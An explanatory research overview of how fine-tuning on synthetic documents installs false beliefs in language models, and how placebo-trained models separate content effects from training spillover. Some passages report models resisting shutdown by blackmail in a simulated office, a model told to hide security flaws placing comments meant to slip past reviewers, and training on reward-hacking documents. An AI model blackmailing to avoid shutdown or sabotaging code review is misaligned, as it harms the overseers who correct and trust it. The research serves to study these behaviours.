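# Telling installed beliefs from spillover in fine-tuned language models: measurement designs and placebo controls

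## What is being separated, and why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Researchers can change what a language model asserts about the world by training it further on text, often machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. This training also tends to change the model's answers on matters the documents never touch. Some of these changes come from the content of the documents, while others come from the training itself and might have occurred with different documents.

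In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, each on roughly 40,000 documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its invented assistant, PRISM-4. One document is a letter from the company's billing department to Stanford University about a disputed invoice. Training raised the probability the model gave to these names being real from about 25 to about 95 per cent, as one would expect. But it also raised the average probability for invented names with no connection to the documents, such as a company called Orrenhaus Labs, from about 6 to about 60 per cent. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran a version of the same test on smaller models, each trained on a single false fact, and these too became worse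 at telling real things from invented ones.

Comparing the model before and after training shows both changes but not what caused either. The model may have learned from the story of Nexus Research that unfamiliar companies usually exist, or the same training on 40,000 documents about any subject might have had the same effect.

### How researchers put a claim into a model

In *pre-training*, developers adjust a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to better predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Formally, they minimise the average of −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. *Fine-tuning* is any further training on a smaller, more selective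 body of text.

Many researchers fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. In the most common kind, LoRA, the change to each layer is the product of two narrow matrices, which keeps the number of trained values low. Removing the adapter exactly restores the *untouched model* (the model before the fine-tuning under study), so it is always available for comparison.

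*Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) trains a model on machine-written documents that treat the target claim as true, as if the documents were ordinary pre-training text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. One of its false claims, that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, will serve as an example.

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, doesn't settle whether the year would have a different length or something would preserve it. A language model uses the description to propose types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then particular documents within each type.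 It writes these out in full, then criticises and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of the finished documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an adapter on the mixture, using the next-token objective of pre-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports similar numbers, with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, for one false fact.

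Slocum and colleagues start every synthetic document with a marker that the model sees but does not learn to produce, and they add the web pages. They take both steps because the model trained without them was too likely to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

Sutradhar and Roger mention other uses of SDF, including safety evaluations in which the model should not believe it is being evaluated, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it or to test whether others can find it. Researchers have also used SDF to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. The documents can affect a model's behaviour as well as its factual answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which documents that discussed a model's tendency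 to exploit flaws in its scoring, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease that behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) apply the method to values. After pre-training, they train the model on documents about its intended character, and then do alignment fine-tuning, which is meant to make it behave as its developers want. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could then end up with different values.

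### Belief, installation, propagation and spillover

Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does, and most of the field uses some version of this restricted meaning of "belief". It makes no claim about experience and doesn't assume that the belief sits in a single place in the network. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies in behaviour rather than crisp beliefs that one could simply check. The *target belief* is the claim that a corpus (the body of training text) is written to install.

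| Term | Meaning | Example question, where the target belief is that cakes bake at 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A pattern of answers and behaviour that fits holding a claim true | "How hot should the oven be for a sponge cake?" |
| Installation | The change in the target belief that the corpus causes | The same question, put to the model with and without the training |
| Propagation | Change on claims that follow from the target belief, or are made likelier by it, and so should change if it is held | "What should a bakery budget each year for maintaining its ovens?" |
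| Spillover | Change on questions, preferences or behaviour that the corpus neither states nor implies | "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?" |

Usage varies a little. Nutter and colleagues, for instance, use "installation" to mean the level of belief a model reaches after training, and report the unmodified model's level for reference.

Propagation is normally a good sign. Ovens that run hotter wear out sooner, so a model that raises its estimate of the maintenance budget is using the claim and not merely repeating it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained on the discovery of a new planet, which might then find it more likely that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. Spillover is different from propagation, but both can occur in the same model. The study tested two sizes of model, and the smaller one, with 3 billion parameters,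 shifted its related beliefs in the expected direction but also shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same.

Propagation and spillover are not always easy to tell apart. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the standpoint of someone who believes they are incapable. They then asked the models factual questions that the models had previously answered correctly. These models replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on reactions from the opposite belief. This suggests spillover, because the training text did not tell the models to withhold answers, but it could also be propagation, since someone who believes they are incapable might well hold back. Researchers therefore have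 to decide, before looking at the results, which changes the target belief would lead them to expect.

### Splitting the change in two

The table above sorts changes by subject but doesn't show what caused them. To find the cause, the researcher needs another model, trained on a *placebo corpus*. This corpus matches the target corpus in form, amount and training recipe but lacks the target content. It may be ordinary web text or documents about something else.

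Let Y be any measured outcome, such as the share of answers that give 450°F, or the probability that the model puts on Orrenhaus Labs being real. Write Y(untouched), Y(placebo) and Y(target) for its value in the untouched model, in the model trained on the placebo corpus and in the model trained on the target corpus. Then:

total change = Y(target) − Y(untouched)

procedure effect = Y(placebo) − Y(untouched)

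content effect = Y(target) − Y(placebo)

The procedure effect and the content effect always add up to the total change, because Y(placebo) cancels. But interpreting them as the effects of procedure and content requires assuming that training on the target corpus would have produced the same procedure effect as training on the placebo corpus.

A before-and-after comparison measures only the total change in a trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, define spillover this way, as the change in one trait when they train or prompt a model to show another. They found that part of this change did not depend on which trait they had targeted. They call this part drift. It moved one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, back towards its base version, as if some of the post-training had been undone.

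An experiment with prompts shows how misleading the total can be. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), placing a list of French–English word pairs before each question in an English test raised the score of a small model trained on French by 2.33 points. Random, unrelated statements in the same position raised it by 2.60, so the first gain is not evidence that the vocabulary helped. The model was not trained further, so "procedure" here means only the presence of extra text, but the subtraction is the same.

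*Small edits, large models* (2026) gives figures for a case with training. One model was trained on animal-welfare text, the target, and another on control text about other subjects. The outcome is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On animal-welfare text, the untouched model scored 11.9, the control-trained model 12.4 and the target-trained model 8.4. On the control text, the untouched model scored 15.5, the control-trained model 11.4 and the target-trained model 16.1. Subtracting the scores gives the following differences.

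| Outcome | Total change | Procedure effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English test score, in points (*Right Tool, Right Job*) | +2.33 | +2.60 | −0.27 |
| Perplexity on animal-welfare text (*Small edits, large models*) | −3.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| Perplexity on control text (*Small edits, large models*) | +0.6 | −4.1 | +4.7 |

In the middle row, the content accounts for the whole improvement, and the procedure alone made the result slightly worse. In the last row, the target-trained model's ability to predict the control text barely changed, while the control-trained model improved a great deal because it had trained on that kind of text. Subtracting that gain makes the animal-welfare content appear to have made the model much worse at predicting the control text.

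The decomposition applies to the target belief as much as to unrelated outcomes. Measuring whether training installed a broad belief requires a placebo, because training on text that doesn't express the belief can also strengthen it. Wu and colleagues had their models choose among six replies to each of a set of situations, each reply expressing a different belief about the self. In three models, training on emotionally neutral replies alone raised the share of choices expressing "I am worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Training on reactions written from that belief raised it by a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. Anyone who compared only before and after would have attributed the whole increase to the content of those reactions.

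Conversely, a content effect on an unrelated outcome is still spillover, because the corpus neither states nor implies that change. Suppose the cake corpus made a model more willing to believe in invented companies and a well-matched placebo corpus did not. The researcher would then know that something in the cake documents caused the change, such as their confident tone about a falsehood or the invented experts they quote, but it would still be spillover.

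### How far the comparison with a drug trial goes

The word "placebo" comes from medicine. In a drug trial, some patients receive the drug and others receive an identical-looking pill without the active ingredient, so any improvement both groups share cannot be due to that ingredient. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies this design to adapters for small models that write and repair code. One adapter is trained on genuine pairs of task and content, and a placebo adapter is trained on pairs in which the content has been shuffled among the tasks. Both use the same number of pairs, training objective and optimisation settings.

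However, a placebo corpus and a dummy pill equalise different things. Patients who expect to get better often report that they have, and a dummy pill is there largely to equalise that expectation. A model has no expectations about its treatment, so a placebo corpus equalises the training itself. In the Nexus Research runs, that training was about 2,500 successive updates to the adapter, all on documents with no user and no assistant, in a model that post-training had prepared for conversation. A closer parallel is perhaps sham surgery, in which the surgeon makes the incision and closes it without doing the repair.

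The more serious difference is that a dummy pill can be nearly inert, while no training text is. The neutral replies in Wu and colleagues' study changed a belief about self-worth, and the control text in the perplexity example trained the model to predict similar text. A content effect is therefore always the difference between the effects of two texts, so its size can change with the choice of placebo. It is most informative for outcomes that the placebo text teaches the model nothing about.

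### Why the cause matters

Nutter and colleagues give the example of researchers who train a model to lie about one subject and find that it now says false things about others. The model may have generalised, learning to deceive broadly from training data that was dishonest about one subject. Or the training may have damaged its ability to tell real entities from invented ones. A model with that damage will make false statements on many subjects, whether or not its training involved lying.

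Both explanations are plausible. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also behaved badly in areas far from programming. Hunter and colleagues cite this surprise as one reason to study generalisation. The Orrenhaus Labs result shows that training on documents can unintentionally disrupt a model's judgement of what exists.

The two explanations have quite different practical consequences. If the lying generalised, developers have reason to search their training data for small amounts of dishonesty, and the model organism fairly represents a danger that could arise in ordinary training. If the training procedure caused the false statements, the experiment provides little evidence about deception, and the remedy is a gentler procedure. Asking a placebo-trained model the same questions would help to decide between these explanations. If it makes false statements just as often, most of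 the evidence for learned deception is lost. If it stays accurate, the content of the original training data caused the false statements, but the researchers would still have to show that the model was deceiving and had not simply learned that the documents it reads are full of errors.

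## Questioning the model about the target belief

The simplest way to measure installation is to ask the model about the target belief, but a model can repeat a claim from its training documents without treating it as true more generally. It may have inferred the expected answer from the wording of the question, or it may be role-playing. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) proposes four kinds of question, some of which are less prone to such false positives than others.

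### Four ways of asking

Wang and colleagues write two descriptions for each false claim, one of a world where it is true and one of the real world. They generate all four kinds of question automatically from these descriptions.

| Measure, with the original name | What the model has to do | What an item for the cake claim might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice without the true answer (MCQ Knowledge) | Pick the option that matches the documents out of four; the true answer need not be among them | "What oven temperature do professionals use for a sponge cake: 400°F, 425°F, 450°F or 475°F?" |
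| Multiple choice with the true answer (MCQ Distinguish) | Choose between the true version and the false one | "What oven temperature do professionals use for a sponge cake: 350°F or 450°F?" |
| Open question (Open-Ended Belief) | Answer freely; a second language model, the judge, decides which of the two worlds the answer fits | "How should I prepare the oven and the butter for a sponge cake?" |
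| Reasoned comparison (Generative Distinguish) | Read both descriptions, reason about them and say which is more likely to be true | One text recommends 350°F and butter at room temperature, the other 450°F and frozen butter. "Which of these is more likely to be true?" |

Some of the measures alert the model that one version may be false, and some let it reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues expect both to happen in real use, since a model working on a long task may come across evidence for the truth and think about it. They treat the reasoned comparison, which does both, as their strictest measure.

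Their main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually with 40,000 documents per claim. The twelve claims fell into three groups: false versions of events that happened after the model's training data ended, false versions of earlier events (for example, that a Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's pay package), and egregious falsehoods (for example, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location). In every group, training moved the model towards the false version on both kinds of multiple choice and on open questions. In the reasoned comparison, belief fell steadily from the most plausible group to the least.

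The untouched model's scores on the same questions show why these figures need to be read with caution. On multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer, it scored above the 25 per cent expected from chance, because the context or phrasing sometimes gave away the expected option. It also sometimes preferred the false version of events that happened after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues think this is because they had picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version seemed more likely.

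Refusals also make the two models' scores harder to compare. On open questions about news events, the untouched model refused to answer about half the time, giving the event's recency as the reason, while the trained model refused about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues score only the questions that each model answered, so the two scores cover different sets of questions, which could account for part of the difference between them.

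### Putting the false claim in the prompt instead

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Putting the false claim there does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it knew about baking. If the prompted model scores as high as the fine-tuned one, the measure does not separate belief from compliance, and a high score for the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that training changed what it believes.

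This check works best for claims that the model's training data contradicts. If the prompt describes an event from after the training data ended, nothing in that data contradicts it, so it is reasonable for the model to accept the claim.

Wang and colleagues found that the system prompt did as well as SDF or better on plausible claims, and much worse on implausible ones. The measures therefore seem reasonably sound for egregious claims, but the prompt only described the false world and did not tell the model to act as though it believed the description.

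An independent replication tried stronger prompts, using Llama 3.3 70B and a false claim about honey spoiling. With only the claim in the system prompt, the model scored poorly on everything except multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer. Adding ten worked examples whose answers went along with blatant falsehoods raised its scores above the fine-tuned model's on all four measures. Instructing the model to pretend the claim was true produced scores of 100 per cent on all four. All four measures therefore failed the check, including the reasoned comparison.

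Slocum and colleagues also tested a model instructed to pretend it held the target belief. It scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They take this as evidence that their fine-tuned models, which held up better under scrutiny, were not simply pretending. In the replication, though, the pretending model stayed at or near 100 per cent under similar pressure. In both studies the pretending model had received conflicting instructions, and small differences in wording may have decided which one it followed. Telling a model to be sceptical is therefore not a dependable way to expose role-play.

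### Testing whether the model uses the claim

If a model believes a claim, it should also use it where nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues built their tests around this idea and applied them to 24 false claims, implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knows |
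|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Background knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
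| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

They compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, making each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that did best on the reasoned comparison. AlphaEdit treats a weight matrix as a store that links subjects to objects, and changes it so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F. Since AlphaEdit takes one short association at a time, they split each description of the false world into single-sentence claims.

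Three kinds of task then tested whether the model used the claim. In *downstream tasks*, the model produced work to which the claim was relevant, such as code for a smart oven. *Causal questions* were about a consequence of the claim but didn't mention it, such as the safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery. For *Fermi estimates*, the model roughly calculated a quantity that the claim would affect, such as the bakery maintenance budget in the previous section. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded responses it found ambiguous.

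Prompting and SDF made the model use the claim in all three kinds of task, although less so for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, though it sometimes implanted one aspect of a claim but not a coherent whole. Slocum and colleagues found that short edits lacked the context to tie them together, while longer ones blurred the representations the method relies on. Making more edits did not consistently help.

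The prompted model's success on these tasks shows that indirect questions do not solve the compliance problem, since a model can follow its prompt through several steps of reasoning. Success on them does rule out that a model has only learned to repeat a sentence.

### Scrutiny, argument and evidence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether prompted and SDF models would keep an implanted claim under pressure. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find what was false in a text that agreed with the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the SDF models mostly kept it and, in the debates, often defended it with supporting details from the invented world.

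One of the claims was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022. In fact they rejected it. When warned that its training had included a falsehood, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, while the prompted model answered correctly. The test does distinguish the two methods, but nobody can work out how Kansas voted from common sense, so it is less impressive that the SDF model kept this belief when asked to reason from first principles than it would be for a claim about gravity.

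SDF did badly on claims about gravity. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Neither SDF nor prompting scored high on the reasoned comparison for egregious claims. Asking the model to criticise its own answer and then answer again substantially reduced belief in egregious claims but had much less effect on plausible ones.

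These failures are partly predictable. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues had the model choose between the false claim and the true answer, and measured the probability it gave the false one. This predicted how well SDF would work, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). Signs of belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. Belief in these claims also depended more on having distinct documents. One such claim was that human reviewers ignore any code that follows a comment telling them to. Belief in it on open questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones for the same number of training steps.

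Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Belief in the claims did not consistently fall with longer reasoning, and the model switched position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. They suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning their existing beliefs. If so, the result partly reflects how these models reason, and a model that was better at questioning its own beliefs might recover the truth.

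A drop in belief after a web search is easily misread as evidence that the belief was shallow. When a simulated search returned a description of the real world, the SDF models' belief in the false claim dropped sharply. When the search instead returned the false description to the untouched model, its belief in the claim rose, even though it had previously treated the claim as false. The two shifts were of similar size for most kinds of claim. The drop therefore mainly shows that these models follow search results, whether or not the results agree with what they learned in training.

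### Claims placed in a prompt tag

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a prompted model behave more like one trained with SDF. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a tag in the prompt stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and questioned the model as usual. For comparison, they trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. Most of their results are for Qwen3-8B.

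Their measure of belief is stricter than the ones above. An answer counts only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The score therefore includes the compliance check. When they trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the new fact in about 90 per cent of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20 per cent of responses.

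On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B's stricter rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The model came close to the 25 SDF models on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except for events after its original training data ended, where it tended to cite the prompt.

The SDF models' lead grew when the questions challenged the false fact. In one test, the questions assumed the truth, so the model had to contradict the questioner to stay consistent with the false fact. In the push-back test, the researchers asked the model what it knew about a statement and whether it was accurate, then asked if it was sure, and finally told it that authoritative references contradicted the statement. The SDF models stood by the false fact more often in both tests. In a separate run of the push-back test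 on 80 facts, the original model stood by the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the model trained with tags in 47 per cent. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, raised the 47 per cent to 55 per cent.

A conversation counts as held only if the model asserts the false fact at the start and again after both rebuttals. The rate is therefore a product:

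share held = (share that assert the fact at first) × (share of those that still assert it after both rebuttals)

An untouched model can score near zero just by rejecting the fact in its first answer, so its 0.6 per cent is weak evidence of how readily it gives in. The second factor does not measure belief alone. In one published conversation, about a false founding date for Netflix, the model answers each objection by repeating that the statement is accurate, and its only argument is that reputable sources agree. A model that had become stubborn about everything would pass in the same way. Running the same push-back on true statements, and on false ones unrelated to the training, would show how much of the persistence is specific to the implanted fact.

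### What can distort the scores

Because the questions and the training documents often come from the same description of the false world, a model can do well by recognising familiar phrasing. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate it. At one extreme, the whole corpus consisted of paraphrases of a single description. Scores on direct questions hardly changed, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the indirect tasks. A model can therefore score highly on direct questions even when its learning is quite narrow.

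Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents in everyday language. Belief fell on some measures, most clearly on the reasoned comparison, which presents the model with highly technical descriptions. An obvious possible cause is the mismatch in vocabulary between the documents and the questions, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so Slocum and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Models trained only on English documents still gave the same answers to open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses did not lower belief.

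The judge model introduces its own errors. In both studies it reads a description of each world, and Sutradhar and Roger do not tell it which one is real. It can also label an answer ambiguous, and how those answers are counted affects the result. Suppose 40 of 100 answers fit the false world, 10 fit the real one and 50 are ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous answers, as Slocum and colleagues do, gives a belief rate of 80 per cent. Dividing by all the answers, as Sutradhar and Roger do, gives 40 per cent. Counting all the answers keeps the denominator the same for every model compared.

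A judge may also mistake a mention of the claim for its use. In one set of transcripts, Slocum and colleagues tested an invented theory that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked by Fibonacci ratios. They asked three versions of the model to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining behavioural psychology and quantitative finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model cited the theory and an invented neuroscientist whose work supports it, and estimated about $66 million. The prompted model also cited the theory, but its estimate was $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the model edited with AlphaEdit, which had not used the theory. The prompted model's text therefore suggests that it relied on the theory, although its estimate suggests that it ignored it.

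Training a model against the judge makes this worse. In an early version of their reward-based training, Sutradhar and Roger found that 17 per cent of the rewarded responses were not genuine cases of acting on a belief. They later tightened the procedure, but acknowledge that a reward for not mentioning the tag could teach a model to omit it without changing how much the model believes.

Role-play is harder to rule out, since a model that pretends well enough gives the same answers as one that believes the claim. To give the model a reason to stop pretending, Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm, which the model was trained to avoid. On subtle falsehoods and on events before the training data ended, a model instructed to pretend dropped the claim much more often than the SDF model did. This is better evidence than a direct question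 can give, but it assumes that models stop pretending when the stakes rise, which they do not always do.

Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true, then questioned it without the instruction. The model did not believe the claim. The training affected its answers only when it was told to pretend, which suggests that ordinary SDF does something other than teach a model to pretend.

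Statements and actions can also disagree. The inverse cube law is one case, and Wang and colleagues report a more striking one. They told a model in its system prompt to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and used SDF to implant the claim that reviewers ignore code after certain comments. On the reasoned comparison, the model almost always recognised the claim as false, yet it sometimes placed such comments in its code, as a saboteur who believed the claim would. Questioning alone would have missed this apparent sign of belief. However, simply putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect on the code, so the behaviour is not good evidence of belief.

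A model's actions are evidence of a belief only if the belief would change them. Sutradhar and Roger placed their larger model in a simulated office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and added a statement that the office was real. The model blackmailed in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag and in 13 of 120 without it. The model may not have believed the statement, but there was also little disbelief for the statement to remove, since the model said that the scenario was a test in only 5 of 120 runs without it.

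### What the answers leave open without a comparison model

These studies put the same questions to the untouched model, which corrects for lucky guesses and for false claims that were plausible from the start. This comparison cannot show which part of the remaining change came from the content of the documents. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, refusals fell from about half to about a fifth. The model may have answered more often because it had learned about the events in question, but training on thousands of confident documents about any other recent events might have raised its answer rate just as much. Distinguishing these explanations would require a model trained on those other documents.

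Part of the rise in the belief scores may also be a procedure effect, as with the beliefs about self-worth in the previous section. For the cake claim, fine-tuning could have made the model less resistant to false claims in general. This would inflate the score most on questions that present the false version, as both kinds of multiple choice and the reasoned comparison do. Asking the cake questions of models trained on other false claims would help to detect this effect.

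A comparison model would also help interpret the results under pressure, where a change in general stubbornness or deference can look like a change in belief. But even with a comparison model, questions about the target claim don't show whether the model's answers on other topics have changed. A model could pass every test about cakes and still be much more willing than before to say that an invented company is real.

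## Comparing the trained model with the untouched one on unrelated matters

To look for spillover, researchers ask the trained model about things its documents never cover and compare its answers with the untouched model's. The difference is the total change described in the first section, which does not separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of the training procedure. Researchers still need to measure it first to find out whether the answers changed and by how much.

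### Grading questions by distance

Test questions vary in how closely they relate to the target belief. Those for the cake claim, for example, might fall into four grades.

| Distance from the target belief | Example question | Should the answer change if the model holds the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "What should I set the oven to for a Victoria sponge?" | Yes |
| Consequence | "How often does a bakery need to replace its oven seals?" | Yes, somewhat |
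| Same topic | "How long should bread dough rise?" | No |
| Unrelated | "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?" | No |

Change on a consequence is propagation, while change on the rising time of dough or the reality of Orrenhaus Labs is spillover.

The grades also help identify the cause. An effect of the procedure alone has no connection with baking, so it should be no larger for questions about dough than for questions about companies. If the change shrinks as the questions move away from baking, the content is probably responsible for at least part of it. A change of the same size at every distance is harder to interpret, because it could come from the procedure or from a feature of the documents unrelated to their subject, such as a confident tone. The comparison also requires the untouched model to give its answers with about the same probability at each distance, because an answer with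 55 per cent probability shifts more easily than one with 99 per cent.

### From edited facts to whole documents

Checking what else has changed comes from *knowledge editing*, which alters single facts in a model. Researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard tests. The edited model should give the new object, give it again when the question is reworded, and leave unrelated facts alone. This last test measures specificity, or locality. For instance, after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

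Cohen and colleagues argued that this leaves out the facts that should change with the edit. If Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. They called these changes ripple effects and proposed six criteria for testing them. Four cover facts that should change: logical implications of the edit, two kinds of inference that combine it with another fact, and the same fact under another name for the subject. The other two cover facts that should stay the same, so a model edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling should still know his existing siblings and his mother. On about 5,000 edits, three popular editing methods usually changed the edited fact but often failed to change what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

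These tests depend on the edit being a single fact with a known place in a network of other facts. A corpus of 40,000 documents has no such place, so nobody can list its neighbours. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, developed a measure that works on ordinary text. They trained models on short passages that each contained one of 12 keywords, such as a passage that ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. They then gave the model unfinished sentences about other things, such as the usual colour of sand, and measured how much more likely the keyword had become:

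priming score = average over test sentences of P(keyword after training) ÷ P(keyword before training)

After training on the vermilion passage, the model sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker, though still present, in sentences about countries or jobs, which fits the idea that spillover decreases as the subject gets further from the training passage. Dividing a keyword's rate after training by its rate before can exaggerate small changes. A keyword that rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent scores 100 although the model still hardly ever produces it, while one that rises from 30 to 90 per cent scores 3.

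Sun and colleagues repeated this for 1,320 passages, one at a time. Priming was strongest when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in its passage, and there was little priming above that level. The training recipe was the same throughout, so the differences in priming must have come from the text. But improbable text also causes larger changes to the weights, so these differences may reflect how much the weights changed more than what the model learned.

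For SDF, researchers have mostly replaced lists of neighbouring facts with fixed sets of questions on topics far from any likely corpus, such as whether named things exist, which of two items the model prefers, and who it says it is. They can ask every model the same questions, whatever its documents were about.

### How far the effects reach

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares how far the effects of two kinds of training spread beyond the subject of the training data. In one experiment, training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted answers most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about worldview, but it still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias. In the other, SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers on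 those subjects but did not change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models do use an implanted claim in practical tasks, but the claim was directly relevant to the tasks they tested.

Some shifts extend much further beyond the training topic. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model's answers moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. They measure a shift's *breadth*, which is how far it extends across topics absent from training, and its *amplification*, which is how much stronger it is after fine-tuning than when the model only sees the same examples in its prompt.

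In the text that models learn from, a writer's views on economics often predict their cultural tastes. Subjects that seem unrelated to a person may therefore be closely related in the model. *ChainEdit* (2025), a paper on knowledge editing, mentions a similar idea from earlier work, that side effects are more likely to hit facts the model represents similarly to the edited one.

A plausible link between the training data and a change on an unrelated topic can also mislead. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear political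 lean. If Terry had trained only the coastal model, the change in its political answers might have seemed to result from its preference for coastal teams.

### The entity test

The Orrenhaus Labs result in the first section comes from a test of whether models can still tell real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues built the test from 151 names in four classes.

| Class | Number | Examples |
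|---|---|---|
| Target entities, invented for the training documents | 5 | Nexus Research, PRISM-4 |
| Real entities | 50 | Marie Curie, penicillin, Toyota |
| Fictional entities, from well-known stories | 49 | Sherlock Holmes, Narnia, the Death Star |
| Made-up entities, which appear in no story | 47 | Orrenhaus Labs, Brindlemoor, Fostinel Serum |

The names outside the target class are spread evenly across people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. The researchers searched the web for each made-up name to make sure it matched nothing.

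They insert each name into a short question with the start of an answer, such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is", and read off the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, "real" and "fictional". Because a continuation with more tokens is less probable for that reason alone, they first adjust for length:

adjusted P = P^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the continuation

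belief score = adjusted P(real) ÷ [adjusted P(real) + adjusted P(fictional)]

If the adjusted probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the belief score is 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75 per cent. The researchers average this score over seven wordings of the question and several system prompts, and then compare the classes:

separation = average belief in real entities − average belief in made-up entities

*reality drift* = separation in the untouched model − separation in the trained model

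They calculate separation from the fictional entities in the same way.

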